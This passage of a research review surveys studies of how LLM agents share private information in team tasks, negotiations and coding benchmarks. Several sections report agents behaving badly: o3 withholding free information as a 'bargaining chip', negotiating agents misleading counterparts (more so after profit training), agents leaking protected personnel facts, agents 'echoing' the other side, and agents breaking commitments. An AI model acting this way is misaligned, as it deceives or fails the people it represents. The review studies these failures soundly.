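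The contrast between good answers and poor actions is also less general than the hard set suggests. The researchers generated the hard tasks using a pool of examples, 90% of which were tasks that frontier models had failed, so the low scores for action are partly a result of how the tasks were made. On the standard set, Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini Pro also did better at acting than at answering. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because completing a household job takes many correct steps. The tasks do seem to test the use of divided information, because the researchers kept only those that agents could complete when every agent knew all the secrets.

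### How much is lost when information becomes private

When each member of a team holds part of the information, the team can fail because the information is divided or because its members work together badly. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) provides a full-information control for each possibility. In the task, three directors each see one side of a block structure, and a builder who sees none of it has to reproduce the structure from their instructions. Everyone can see what has been built so far.

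The table shows how much of the structure GPT-4.1-mini added in 20 turns when it played every role.

| Set-up | Progress, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One builder that sees every side | 62.4 |
| Directors and a builder, all of whom see every side | 10.1 |
| Directors with private views and a builder | 5.8 |

Of the 56.6 points lost between the first set-up and the last, 52.3 were lost when the job was divided between agents that all had the same information, and only 4.3 when their views were made private. The first comparison is not entirely fair, because the lone builder had a tool that offered legal moves based on the real target, while the builder in a team had one that estimated the value of each director's instruction. But a team whose members all had the same information still made little progress, so mistakes about what others have seen cannot explain most of the private team's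 failure.

VanderHoeven and colleagues also define how well a listener could recover what a director privately knows from an instruction:

recoverability = |S ∩ D| / |S ∪ (D \ W)|

S is the set of facts the instruction states, D is the set the director sees in its private view, and W is the set already true on the board. The bars count the facts in a set, and D \ W means the facts in D that are not in W. Suppose a director sees four blocks that still need placing. It describes three correctly, omits the fourth and invents a fifth. Three facts are both stated and true, and five are either stated or still needed, so recoverability is 3/5. Recoverability falls when a director omits a fact, as it would under the illusion of transparency, but also when a director states a false one.

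Wrong and irrelevant instructions caused most of the damage. Accurate colours, sizes and positions made moves more likely to succeed. Directors sometimes kept asking for changes after their side was finished, even though it was in plain view. When an untrained Qwen model directed a GPT-4.1-mini builder, longer instructions tended to produce more failed moves, whereas one would expect fewer if the main problem were leaving things out. But the researchers measured how much a director said by length, so they could have missed omissions in long messages.

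When the builder had the tool, prompting it to consider whether each instruction was accurate, relevant and clear raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points. Without the tool, the same prompt did not help. The prompt made almost no difference when GPT-5.4-mini played the directors, possibly because their instructions were already clearer.

### Knowing about a partner and knowing about its surroundings

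Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separately varied what an agent knows about its partner and what it knows about the objects its partner might use. One copy of a model controls a robot and another controls a simulated person, and the two do household chores without being able to message each other. In some runs, an agent can see its partner's current action, such as "Picking apple_0", when they are in the same room. In others, the agents automatically share what they know about where objects are. The researchers also tested whether agents do better when they predict their partner's next action before choosing their own.

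Seeing the partner mainly reduced wasted work. The share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily fell from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Pooling object knowledge left these models' success rates almost unchanged but shortened their runs by about a quarter.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four models, pooling alone reduced success from 60.9% to 54.3%. With both kinds of information, success reached 62.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model could not tell whether it or its partner had observed a pooled fact, because pooled facts are not labeled by source. Missing labels might also lead agents to overestimate what others know. The study did not test either idea, and it ran each configuration only once.

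Asking for predictions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, fell from 82.3% to 75.2% when it had no other information about its partner. The researchers think that an agent may leave a chore undone because it expects its partner to do it. They also suggest that some models predict a partner's actions from what they would do themselves, which would be the same habit that Yuan and colleagues saw in copies of one model predicting each other. When Gemini's two agents pooled their object knowledge, the robot's accuracy in naming the type of action its partner would take rose from 38.0% to 49.4%. Nobody asked the household agents what they believed about each other's knowledge, so these results don't measure a transparency gap.

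### Agents that send everything they have

Strong models almost always share the needed information when the task is simple enough. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2026) splits a puzzle between two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice knows only the order of some shapes, and Bob knows only the colour of each one. GPT-5 solved every puzzle, and Claude 4.0 missed only one of the 30 smallest ones. With 20 shapes, GPT-5 finished 29 of 30 puzzles within two turns by sending all the information it had.

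As the puzzles grew, older models tended to exchange only a few pieces of information at a time. Llama 3.3 70B solved all the puzzles with five shapes and none with 20. Claude 3.5 solved 80% of those with 20, and in one of them Alice's opening message asked about only "the first few shapes". Errors accumulated over these longer exchanges. When the researchers added ten false shapes to Alice's clues, Claude 3.5 solved 3.3% of the five-shape puzzles, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 still solved them all. When GPT-5 played Alice, it gave Bob the full list of shapes and asked for the colour of each, or the word "invalid" if the shape was not part of the puzzle.

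An agent that was confident its partner already had its information would have little reason to send all of it. Sending everything therefore counts against a strong illusion of transparency in these models, at least when the division of information is obvious, as it is to an Alice with no colours. But an agent that sends everything doesn't need to work out what its partner lacks, so it could overrate its partner's knowledge and still solve the puzzle.

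This helps to explain how GPT-5 could score perfectly on AsymPuzl and so poorly on HiddenBench. AsymPuzl doesn't limit message length, and agents can see that information is missing. In HiddenBench, agents are asked to write only a sentence or two and aren't told that anything is missing. GPT-5's reasoning was also restricted in the worst case on HiddenBench. An agent with thousands of tool outputs in its context window is arguably closer to the HiddenBench setting, since it can't send everything and isn't shown what its counterpart lacks.

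Two other studies also provide little evidence that agents take their private information for granted. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, split the rules of a sorting puzzle between two agents that did not know which rules the other had. Agents that could only ask for rules generally did better than agents that could only volunteer them, because volunteered rules were often redundant or irrelevant to the partner. The researchers had trained most of these agents on example games, so the result is weak evidence of what models assume by default, but it does show that telling a partner too much can be unhelpful. People who played with the agents found the silent ones more confusing, though those games took about as many steps.

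Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, found that pairs of GPT-4o agents solved 60.5% of visual puzzles of four kinds, and 70.5% with added instructions on how to repair misunderstandings. They report that agents tend to comply too readily with a partner, while people tend to rely too much on their own point of view. An overly compliant agent gives its own information too little weight, so the illusion of transparency would not explain its failures.

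Newer models have since replaced all the models in these team studies, and the main results don't cover the GPT-6 models that Zhang and Liu tested. The low scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models are therefore weak evidence about current agents. AsymPuzl suggests that some of these failures disappear as models improve, but others may persist.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a task in which an agent can hardly be mistaken about what its teammates know. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information and need pieces from the others to complete jobs. A public directory shows who holds each piece, and agents can ask for what they need. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. The researchers instruct every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

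A simple program that asks for every missing piece, answers every request and submits each finished job completes about 204 jobs in 20 rounds. The table shows the models' results as a percentage of that number. The third column gives results when software answers all the requests. The fourth gives results when software makes all the requests, so the agents only have to answer them and submit finished jobs.

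| Model | No automation | Answers automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |

OpenAI's o3 could ask for the pieces it needed and finish jobs, since it reached 94.9% when software answered requests in its place. It did badly when the agents had to answer each other. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of o3's recorded private thoughts and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no market and the agent had nothing to gain from bargaining.

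The researchers conclude that these agents withheld information deliberately. This is convincing for o3, although some of its reasoning suggests confusion about the rules. One agent planned to wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", even though it would have kept its copy after sending. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which answered 94.6% of requests with the correct information when there was no automation. Its output fell by about two-thirds when software made more complete requests on its behalf. An agent that preferred to withhold should have done so in both conditions, so the volume of automated requests may have contributed to the drop.

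A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a job, nearly tripled o3's output, and an explicit instruction to request, send and submit raised it by 83%. Neither change gave the agents new information about who knew what, because the directory already showed them. In a team without such a directory, an observer could easily mistake the same withholding for a belief that everyone already had the information.

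## Negotiation experiments with private information

In a negotiation, an agent often has a good reason to withhold information, so its silence is even weaker evidence of what it thinks the other side knows than it would be in a team task. Asking the negotiators what they think is more direct, and psychologists have done this with people.

### What people think they have given away

Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), in *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations*, had 12 pairs of students play university provosts dividing eight psychologists between two campuses. Each student had a confidential report that gave every psychologist a value between −5 and +5 points. After about five minutes, and again at the end, the students named the psychologists they thought their partner valued most and least. They also estimated the probability that their partner would correctly name theirs. The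 researchers pointed out that a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

The average estimate minus the partners' actual success rate is the transparency gap.

| When, and which psychologist | Average estimate | Partners who were right | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, most valuable | 69% | 71% | −2 |
| Early, least valuable | 58% | 50% | 8 |
| End, most valuable | 72% | 58% | 14 |
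| End, least valuable | 76% | 63% | 13 |

Only the two gaps at the end were statistically reliable. For the most valuable psychologist, the gap opened because the students' partners got worse at naming the right one, while the students' own estimates hardly changed. The partners may have got worse because the pair had by then discussed all eight psychologists and the trade-offs between them.

The students in the first study were trying to conceal their preferences. In a second study, 240 business students negotiated in groups of six over a new seaport, as part of a course that taught them to share some of their preferences. The student who represented the port's investors estimated how many of the other five would correctly identify the importance of each of five issues to the investors. After the final vote, these representatives overestimated the number for the four most important issues.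 The second study is closer to the situation of most agents, which write messages to inform someone.

The third study separated the illusion from the curse of knowledge. Observers who had not taken part in the negotiation read one negotiator's confidential instructions, watched a video of the negotiation and made the same estimates. Their estimates averaged 56%, compared with 64% for the negotiators. Observers who had a seller's instructions overestimated the buyer's success by 12 points for the most important psychologists and 19 for the least important, while the sellers overestimated it by 20 and 25. Knowledge alone could therefore explain more than half of the sellers' error, though this figure is rough because there were only 12 pairs. Observers who had a buyer's instructions did not reliably overestimate.

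Van Boven and colleagues attribute the rest of the error to the negotiators' sense that their reactions had given them away, "a blush here, an averted gaze there". Agents that exchange text have no similar signals. In an earlier experiment by Vorauer and Claude, which Van Boven and colleagues discuss, people exchanged only written notes. They overestimated how well others could discern their goals, but no more than informed observers did. If the illusion of transparency includes only the error beyond that of informed observers, agents might show only the curse of knowledge. The transparency gap includes both errors, because it measures how far a belief is from the truth, whatever the cause.

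Van Boven and colleagues also suggest how the illusion could harm a negotiation. People who think they have already revealed a lot may hold back, see the other side as less open than themselves, and then hold back even more. The three studies did not test this.

### The nearest test on agents

No published study appears to have asked negotiating agents for the same estimates. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Mind or Message?* (this is not the Li of the hidden-profile study). They ran 160 negotiations over a job offer or a supply contract. Each agent had a private table showing how many points it would earn from each of five issues. Afterwards, they had a single model stand in for each negotiator, using that negotiator's table and the transcript to answer questions about the partner.

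The model correctly named its partner's top issue 51.2% of the time. When asked what the partner believed the model's top issue was, it answered with its true top issue 68.8% of the time. Li and colleagues describe such an answer as an assumption of transparency. The model credited partners with knowing its top issue almost 18 percentage points more often than they did.

This resembles the result for people, but it is not a transparency gap, because the model gave a single answer rather than a probability. An agent that thought there was a 40% chance that its partner had identified its top issue, and a 15% chance for each of the other four, would name its true top issue every time and score 100%. It would still be underestimating its partner, which was right 51.2% of the time.

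The model's answers also matched what the partner actually believed 72.5% of the time. Together, the three percentages imply that when the partner was mistaken, the model wrongly credited the partner with the right answer between 36% and 46% of the time, and correctly predicted the partner's mistake between 44% and 54% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the answers came mainly from the transcript that both sides could see. However, the same model answered for both sides, so some of the agreement may come from a model predicting itself, as in Yuan and colleagues' game with coloured balls.

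In a further test, private information affected what the model thought its partner wanted. Li and colleagues gave an outside reader the same transcript with different private tables. The reader identified the partner's top issue 66.6% of the time when its own table matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when its table had the opposite priorities. Rewriting the partner's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points. The reader was projecting its own preferences onto the partner. This error is related to the illusion of transparency but differs from it, because an agent can think that its partner shares its preferences without thinking that the partner knows what those preferences are.

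The agents agreed on a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations. Yet in 76.6% of the deals, they missed the best outcome on the one issue where both wanted the same thing, about as often as if they had picked at random from the deals acceptable to both. The agents may have thought their wishes were too obvious to state, or they may have missed the shared interest because they expected conflict, as human negotiators often do.

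Experimenters could repeat the first two human studies with few changes. After a negotiation, one copy of each agent would name the partner's top issue, and another would estimate the probability that the partner could name the agent's top issue. Using separate copies would prevent one question from influencing the answer to the other, a problem that Guo and colleagues found in the Director Task. The third study is harder to repeat. An observer model that reads an agent's instructions and the transcript has almost all the information the agent had, except perhaps its private reasoning, so there may be no difference between them to measure. In the study by Li and colleagues, an outside reader identified the partner's top issue about as well (53.8%) as a model in the negotiator's place.

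### A shared pool and private projects

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied what agents do with private information in a four-round game. Two agents buy from a shared supply of resources, for example 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a budget and three private projects that turn certain resources into points. Each can send up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases simultaneously. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any resource, neither scores in that round. Each then sees what the other bought, but not the other's score.

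The scenarios differed in how far the agents' goals conflicted. In one, each agent's best project gives 9 points for every three stone, and one of the two projects also needs some wood. Either agent could earn 27 points alone by using nine stone. Together they can earn at most 29, if one takes nine stone and the other does a poor project worth 2 points in total. The compatibility ratio divides this joint maximum by the sum of the individual maximums, which gives 29/54, or about 0.54. An even split of the stone seems fair but would yield only 22 points. Other scenarios had ratios of about 0.8 and 1, where 1 means that both agents can achieve their individual best at the same time.

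Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all six possible pairings. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve alone, on its first attempt, with full information, so the pairs' failures are unlikely to reflect an inability to do the sums. As a baseline, some pairs played without messages. In the scenarios with the most conflict, these pairs achieved 18.0% of the best possible joint score, compared with 63.2% for pairs that could talk.

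Even with messages, agents exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds. In one game, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood, and its partner agreed. The agent then bought all 10 wood, and its partner bought 2 wood as agreed, so they exceeded the supply and neither scored. Yao and colleagues describe the agent as having forgotten its own proposal, but it seems to have forgotten only part of the agreement, because in its reasoning it still referred to how much stone the partner would take "as discussed".

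### A partner that forgets

In half of the games, the software cleared one player's context after each round, while the other player kept its memory. This could have been a good test of whether agents assume that others remember what they remember, but the researchers gave the player that kept its memory the correct second-order belief. According to the prompts in the appendix, they told it, "You are playing against a DIFFERENT opponent each round."

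The resets reduced the share of rounds with the best joint result by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini when each played a copy of itself. Given the notice, the most likely reason is that the pairs had to restart their discussion each round. Claude did slightly better with resets. Qwen also did slightly better with resets when the agents' goals were fully compatible, because pairs with a shared history often repeated the same purchases after a round they could have improved on. They did this in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 for pairs with resets.

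A version without the notice would be a better test of the illusion, as long as the player whose memory had been cleared showed some sign of it, such as introducing its projects again. Researchers could then measure how long its partner kept referring to earlier rounds. The same situation can arise when an agent's counterpart compacts its context partway through a long exchange.

### What changes when both sides see everything

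Yao and colleagues also ran 120 games in which each agent's system prompt included both agents' projects. They ran these games only with Qwen and GPT-5 mini. The table compares them with the ordinary games between the same two models.

| Measure | Private projects | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds in which purchases exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
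| Share of the best possible joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Improvable purchases that the pair repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |

A model judge applied the label "misaligned mental models" when the agents' messages or purchases showed incompatible assumptions about the rules, the limits or each other's projects, and the agents did not resolve the difference in that round. The judge agreed moderately with human annotators on this label (kappa 0.53) and slightly more on abandoned agreements (0.63).

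Revealing the projects eliminated almost all of the misaligned models but only about a third of the rounds in which purchases exceeded the supply. The shortfall from the best possible joint score fell by a little over a quarter, from 20.4 to 14.7 points, and the rate of best joint results did not improve. For this pairing, unshared information about projects therefore explains perhaps a quarter to a third of the lost value and the failed rounds, and none of the failure to reach the best joint result.

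An illusion of transparency about projects can explain only part of that quarter to a third, because agents can also lose points simply by not knowing each other's projects, even when they make no mistake about who knows what. These are also net effects. Revealing the projects made agents twice as likely to repeat purchases they could have improved on, apparently because they settled on a plan early and stopped negotiating, and this may have hidden some of the benefit. In a small variant of 12 games that also revealed how each agent was rewarded, the rate of best joint results rose to 64.6%.

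The misaligned rounds include some of the clearest signs that agents treat private context as shared. In one game, an agent told its partner that "according to my game rules" project_c required two stone. The partner replied that its own project_c needed five gold. Each had a different project with the same name, and each continued to treat its own description as correct. In another game, an agent told its partner, "your project descriptions don't match the rule sheet I have". The system prompt had stated that the other party had its own projects with different requirements, but these agents apparently failed to keep this in mind.

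Both agents had projects named project_a, project_b and project_c, which probably contributed to the confusion. An agent that saw both lists together could easily tell them apart. Repeating the ordinary games with distinct names would show how much of the 37.5% came from the shared names.

Other behaviour is hard to reconcile with a general belief that the partner already knows. Across the 720 games, agents volunteered details of their projects in 55.7% of rounds, and they did so in 61.3% of rounds even when the researchers had revealed everyone's projects. This could be habit, or the agents may have thought that their partner had not seen their list. An agent that can read its partner's projects can't necessarily tell that the partner can read its own, so both may know the information without it being common ground.

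Prompts had mixed effects. In 20 games between Qwen and Claude with strongly conflicting goals, an instruction to begin by sharing project details reduced the share of rounds that exceeded the supply from 28.7% to 17.5% and raised the rate of best joint results from 20.7% to 28.8%. An instruction to reason about the other party's goals lowered the rate of best joint results to 16.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues likewise found that household agents did worse when they first had to predict what their partner would do.

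### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents may also understand the other side accurately but make little use of that understanding. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted.

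The informed agents took in this information. Before the first offer, one buyer noted in its reasoning that the seller wanted a higher price, preferred sedans and liked annual service. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers' statements about the seller's main priorities were correct more than 70% of the time.

The information did not reliably help the agent that had it. When only the seller was informed, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. The prompt had told informed agents never to concede what the other side wanted without getting something in return, but when they made concessions, they typically gained little or nothing on their own priorities. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how important price was to either agent. A template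 that made agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return did not make deals more efficient, and it raised the share of informed negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%. With DeepSeek-R1, too, the informed seller did not benefit and the template did not help.

These beliefs are about what the other side wants, so they don't show whether an agent overestimates what the other side knows. However, they are evidence that inferring an agent's beliefs from a bad deal is unreliable. A researcher who saw only the informed seller's poor result might conclude that the seller had misunderstood the buyer, but its reasoning shows that it often hadn't.

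### Misleading the other side

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied bargaining over cheap goods such as rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller has a minimum. If the buyer would pay up to $2.00 and the seller would accept as little as $1.00, they have $1.00 to divide. In each of up to six rounds, both agents send a message and a price. Once the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In some conditions, only one agent knows both limits, while the other knows its own limit and a range for its opponent's.

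Across five models, informed agents often misled their opponents. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". A model judge rated informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true and 2 is withholding information without lying. Uninformed agents scored slightly above the midpoint of a similar scale for trust.

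These misleading claims have the effect of deliberate concealment. They are evidence against the illusion of transparency, because a seller that thought the buyer could see its true limit would gain nothing by overstating it. But the claims could also be a habit learned from human bargaining. The researchers rated honesty only when at least one agent was uninformed. They could have checked for habit by also rating it when both agents knew both limits, since claims that rely on the other side's ignorance should then disappear.

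The uninformed agents got the better deals, taking 58% to 70% of the money being divided, although standard bargaining theory generally predicts the reverse. Because these agents didn't know their opponent's true limit, they often opened with a price beyond it, which worked like a tough negotiating position.

The informed agents opened slightly less aggressively than agents did when both sides were informed, and they conceded more. An illusion of transparency probably does not fully explain this soft bargaining. An agent that expected its opponent to see through a high demand would ask for less, but it should still bargain as it does when both sides are informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an agent may settle too easily once it knows that a mutually beneficial deal exists.

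Training can make an agent more deceptive even when each side's information stays the same. When the researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit as either buyer or seller, it got better prices, but its honesty ratings fell by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. If an agent trained this way leaves something out, the omission is even weaker evidence that it believes the other side already knows.

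### Whom to tell, and whose side to take

Many agents have to share some facts while keeping others secret. In *SOTOPIA-TOM*, YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents that could send public or private messages. Each agent's facts were labeled as ones it could share with everyone, share privately or not share at all. Every agent also had a guide to which role was likely to know what. In one scenario about layoffs, a human resources agent revealed in the public channel that a particular employee was on protected leave, and a manager asked the finance agent a policy question instead of asking human resources.

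A combined score measured whether agents shared what they should, asked the right colleague, worked quickly and kept secrets. GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, at 62%. With GPT-4o, a prompting method based on tracking others' beliefs cut the rate of serious privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7% and raised the combined score from 15% to 40%. Thinking about the other party did harm in the resource game, and the difference may be that the labels and the guide here gave agents reliable information to reason from.

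An illusion of transparency could cause leaks as well as silence. A human resources agent that thought everyone knew about the leave might mention it in passing, without seeing this as a disclosure. It might also leak the fact because it overlooked the label or chose the wrong channel. YS and colleagues scored what agents said and asked, and those scores don't distinguish these causes.

Sometimes an agent stops speaking for its own side, a failure that Shekkizhar and colleagues call echoing. In one hotel negotiation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the other agent accepted. Across more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting, and customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Echoing typically appeared after seven or more turns.

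More reasoning did not reduce echoing, with rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. Llama-3.1-8B echoed in only 11.5% of conversations, so small model size alone does not explain the problem. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing but did not eliminate it, and requiring structured responses at certain points brought it down to 9%. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed deal, so a developer who tracked only completed deals would miss the problem.

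An echoing agent adopts its partner's point of view, whereas an agent under the illusion of transparency attributes its own knowledge to its partner. Both errors could come from losing track of which party a piece of text belongs to, but no experiment has tested for a common cause. They can also produce the same behavior. If a buyer's agent stops mentioning its budget, it may be acting as if the seller already knows the figure, or it may have started arguing for the seller. Asking a copy of the agent at that point whose interests it represents would help distinguish the two.

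## Failures recorded in coding teams and deployed agent systems

Researchers also study agents by sorting failed runs by cause. The runs come from benchmarks or from programmers' ordinary work, so the tasks are longer and more realistic than in most experiments. But the records contain only what an agent wrote and did, so researchers have to infer what the agent thought its counterpart knew.

### Two programmers in separate workspaces

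*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Both agents start from the same code, and each adds a different feature. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the code, so it can't see its partner's changes. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message enters the recipient's context window when the recipient takes its next step. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

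The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that the two in each task could work together. But in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflicted when merged, so the agents usually had to coordinate.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features itself. The single agent had all the information, but it also had no separate work to merge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing information from the effect of merging. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

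Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without the message tool. This made no significant difference to success for any of the five models, even though agents with the tool spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messages did reduce merge conflicts for four of the models. When the first turn included a plan, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Agents in runs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths.

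The messages often settled who would edit which lines but not what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents agreed on line ranges but never discussed the parameter values their code should use. An agent that thought its partner already knew the right values would have had no reason to mention them. But the agents may also not have realised that the values mattered to their partners, which would be a problem of selection.

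### Messages that arrived and had no effect

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs themselves and sorted them by underlying cause.

| Cause | Share of runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly said what it was doing, but the other acted as if that work was not being done |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
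| Communication | 26% | Agents failed to share information or to answer each other |

In one expectation failure, an agent announced that it would edit prompts.py and call a function its partner was writing. The partner said where it would insert its own code. The first agent still proceeded as if that code would not exist, and the merge failed.

In this case the partner sent the information and the recipient failed to use it, which Chu and Shen would call a failure of utilization. The illusion of transparency is a different error, in which the sender assumes the recipient knows more than it does. A fuller message helps with that error, but not when the recipient ignores information it already has.

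The abstract of *CooperBench* makes these errors easy to confuse. It reports mistaken expectations about others' "plans, observations, and communication", which could include an agent overestimating how much its partner has seen. But the definition behind the 42% figure covers only cases where an agent had clearly said what it was doing.

Omissions would mostly fall under communication, which accounts for 13 of the 50 runs (26%). The published example of a communication failure is an agent that asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. The other agent might have thought its preference was already clear, or it might have overlooked the question. The 26% is therefore closer to an upper limit on failures caused by the illusion than an estimate of them. With such a small sample, the order of the causes is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 29% to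 56% for expectation failures and 16% to 40% for communication failures.

Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, because users may try to mislead them. Khatua and colleagues suggest that this training is one reason agents ignore what their partners say. For example, an agent told that its partner has added a function at line 50 may check its own copy of the code, find nothing there, and carry on as if the function did not exist. The researchers call this hypothesis the "trust paradox" but did not test it.

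*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that agents do not generally distrust their partners. In more than 2,500 runs, the study found no case where an agent went back to a source to test a partner's factual claim. One agent relied on web pages that its partners had quoted, and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them. However, these agents ran on newer models, and a quoted web page doesn't conflict with anything the recipient can see, whereas an agent told about a function can see that it is missing from its own copy of the code.

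A direct test would be to have the software confirm to the recipient that the partner's change exists. If distrust is the cause, this confirmation should help even if it gives no new information about what the change does.

Later results suggest that how a team is organised makes a large difference. In May 2026, the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reported a rerun in which pairs that shared code through the version-control system git passed 51% of tasks and a single agent passed 56%. A team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a scratchpad passed 61%. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents turn recurring problems into rules that software enforces. It passed 79.1% of the tasks that remained after the researchers excluded 183 as broken. On 47 tasks with the same model throughout, a single agent passed 26, an ordinary pair passed 13 and a pair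 using Relic passed 28.

A newer model still did half as well in an ordinary pair as alone, but better organisation removed the deficit. A task list that every agent can see could be a good basis for common ground. But a lead agent also changes how the team divides its work, so the better scores don't show that a lack of common ground caused the original failures.

### Withheld information and unasked questions

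The causes in *CooperBench* concern pairs of agents whose code has to fit together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general list of 14 failure modes, drawn from the records of seven multi-agent systems, and later studies often reuse it. The modes include withholding information that another agent needs and failing to ask for clarification. Both occur in an example where an agent knew what a phone login required but didn't tell its supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask.

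Cemri and colleagues labelled 6.80% of failures as unasked questions and only 0.85% as withheld information. They interpret failures between agents partly as a breakdown of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. If withholding is really this rare, omissions caused by the illusion of transparency must be even rarer.

But the 0.85% figure depends heavily on the tasks and on how researchers count. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used the same definitions, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and found withheld information in 18.5% of conversations between small models. This is a share of all conversations, whereas the 0.85% is a share of all labelled failures. Some of the conversations also came from HiddenBench, which deliberately divides information between agents and so gives them more to withhold.

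After training, the agents ignored their teammates less often and were less likely to proceed without clarification, but the rate of withholding stayed almost exactly the same, at 18.7%. The withholding label applies to a whole conversation and doesn't count how many private facts the agents shared, so it could stay the same even if they shared more.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, returned to the records released by Cemri and colleagues to see which failures between agents turned on one agent's picture of another. A run qualified if it met these criteria:

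1. A partner had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge.
2. Another agent acted without correctly taking this into account.
3. The record showed what the agent should have done instead.
4. The researchers could turn the case into a clear question and answer.

They first set aside 258 runs in which an assistant's only partner was a program that executed its code. Of the 242 others they classified, 39 (16%) met all the criteria and 182 did not qualify. The other 21 were ambiguous, often because something else could also have caused the failure.

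Even the 39 are not necessarily cases of the illusion of transparency, because any kind of mistake about a partner meets the criteria. In two examples, an agent makes such a mistake without overestimating what its partner knows. In one, a supervisor agent handles account passwords and overlooks that the agent operating Spotify needs an access token. In the other, a coding agent writes the time in a format that a scheduling program doesn't accept, and the testing agent doesn't catch the mistake.

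The 16% is also a poor guide to how common such mistakes are. The rate was 28 out of 53 when a system called MetaGPT ran on GPT-4o, but zero out of 86 when it ran on CodeLlama, an older model whose records were often full of repeated text. Ishfaq and Melo warn that this difference may reflect how clear the records are rather than how well each model understands its partners. In a trial of the method, two people agreed on 17 of 18 runs, but eight of those runs came from the group with no real partner and were easy to judge.

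### What each agent had in its files

Shekkizhar and colleagues could check agents' statements against logs of what each agent had in its workspace. Their agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and represented different people or organisations in jobs such as legal work, sales and incident response.

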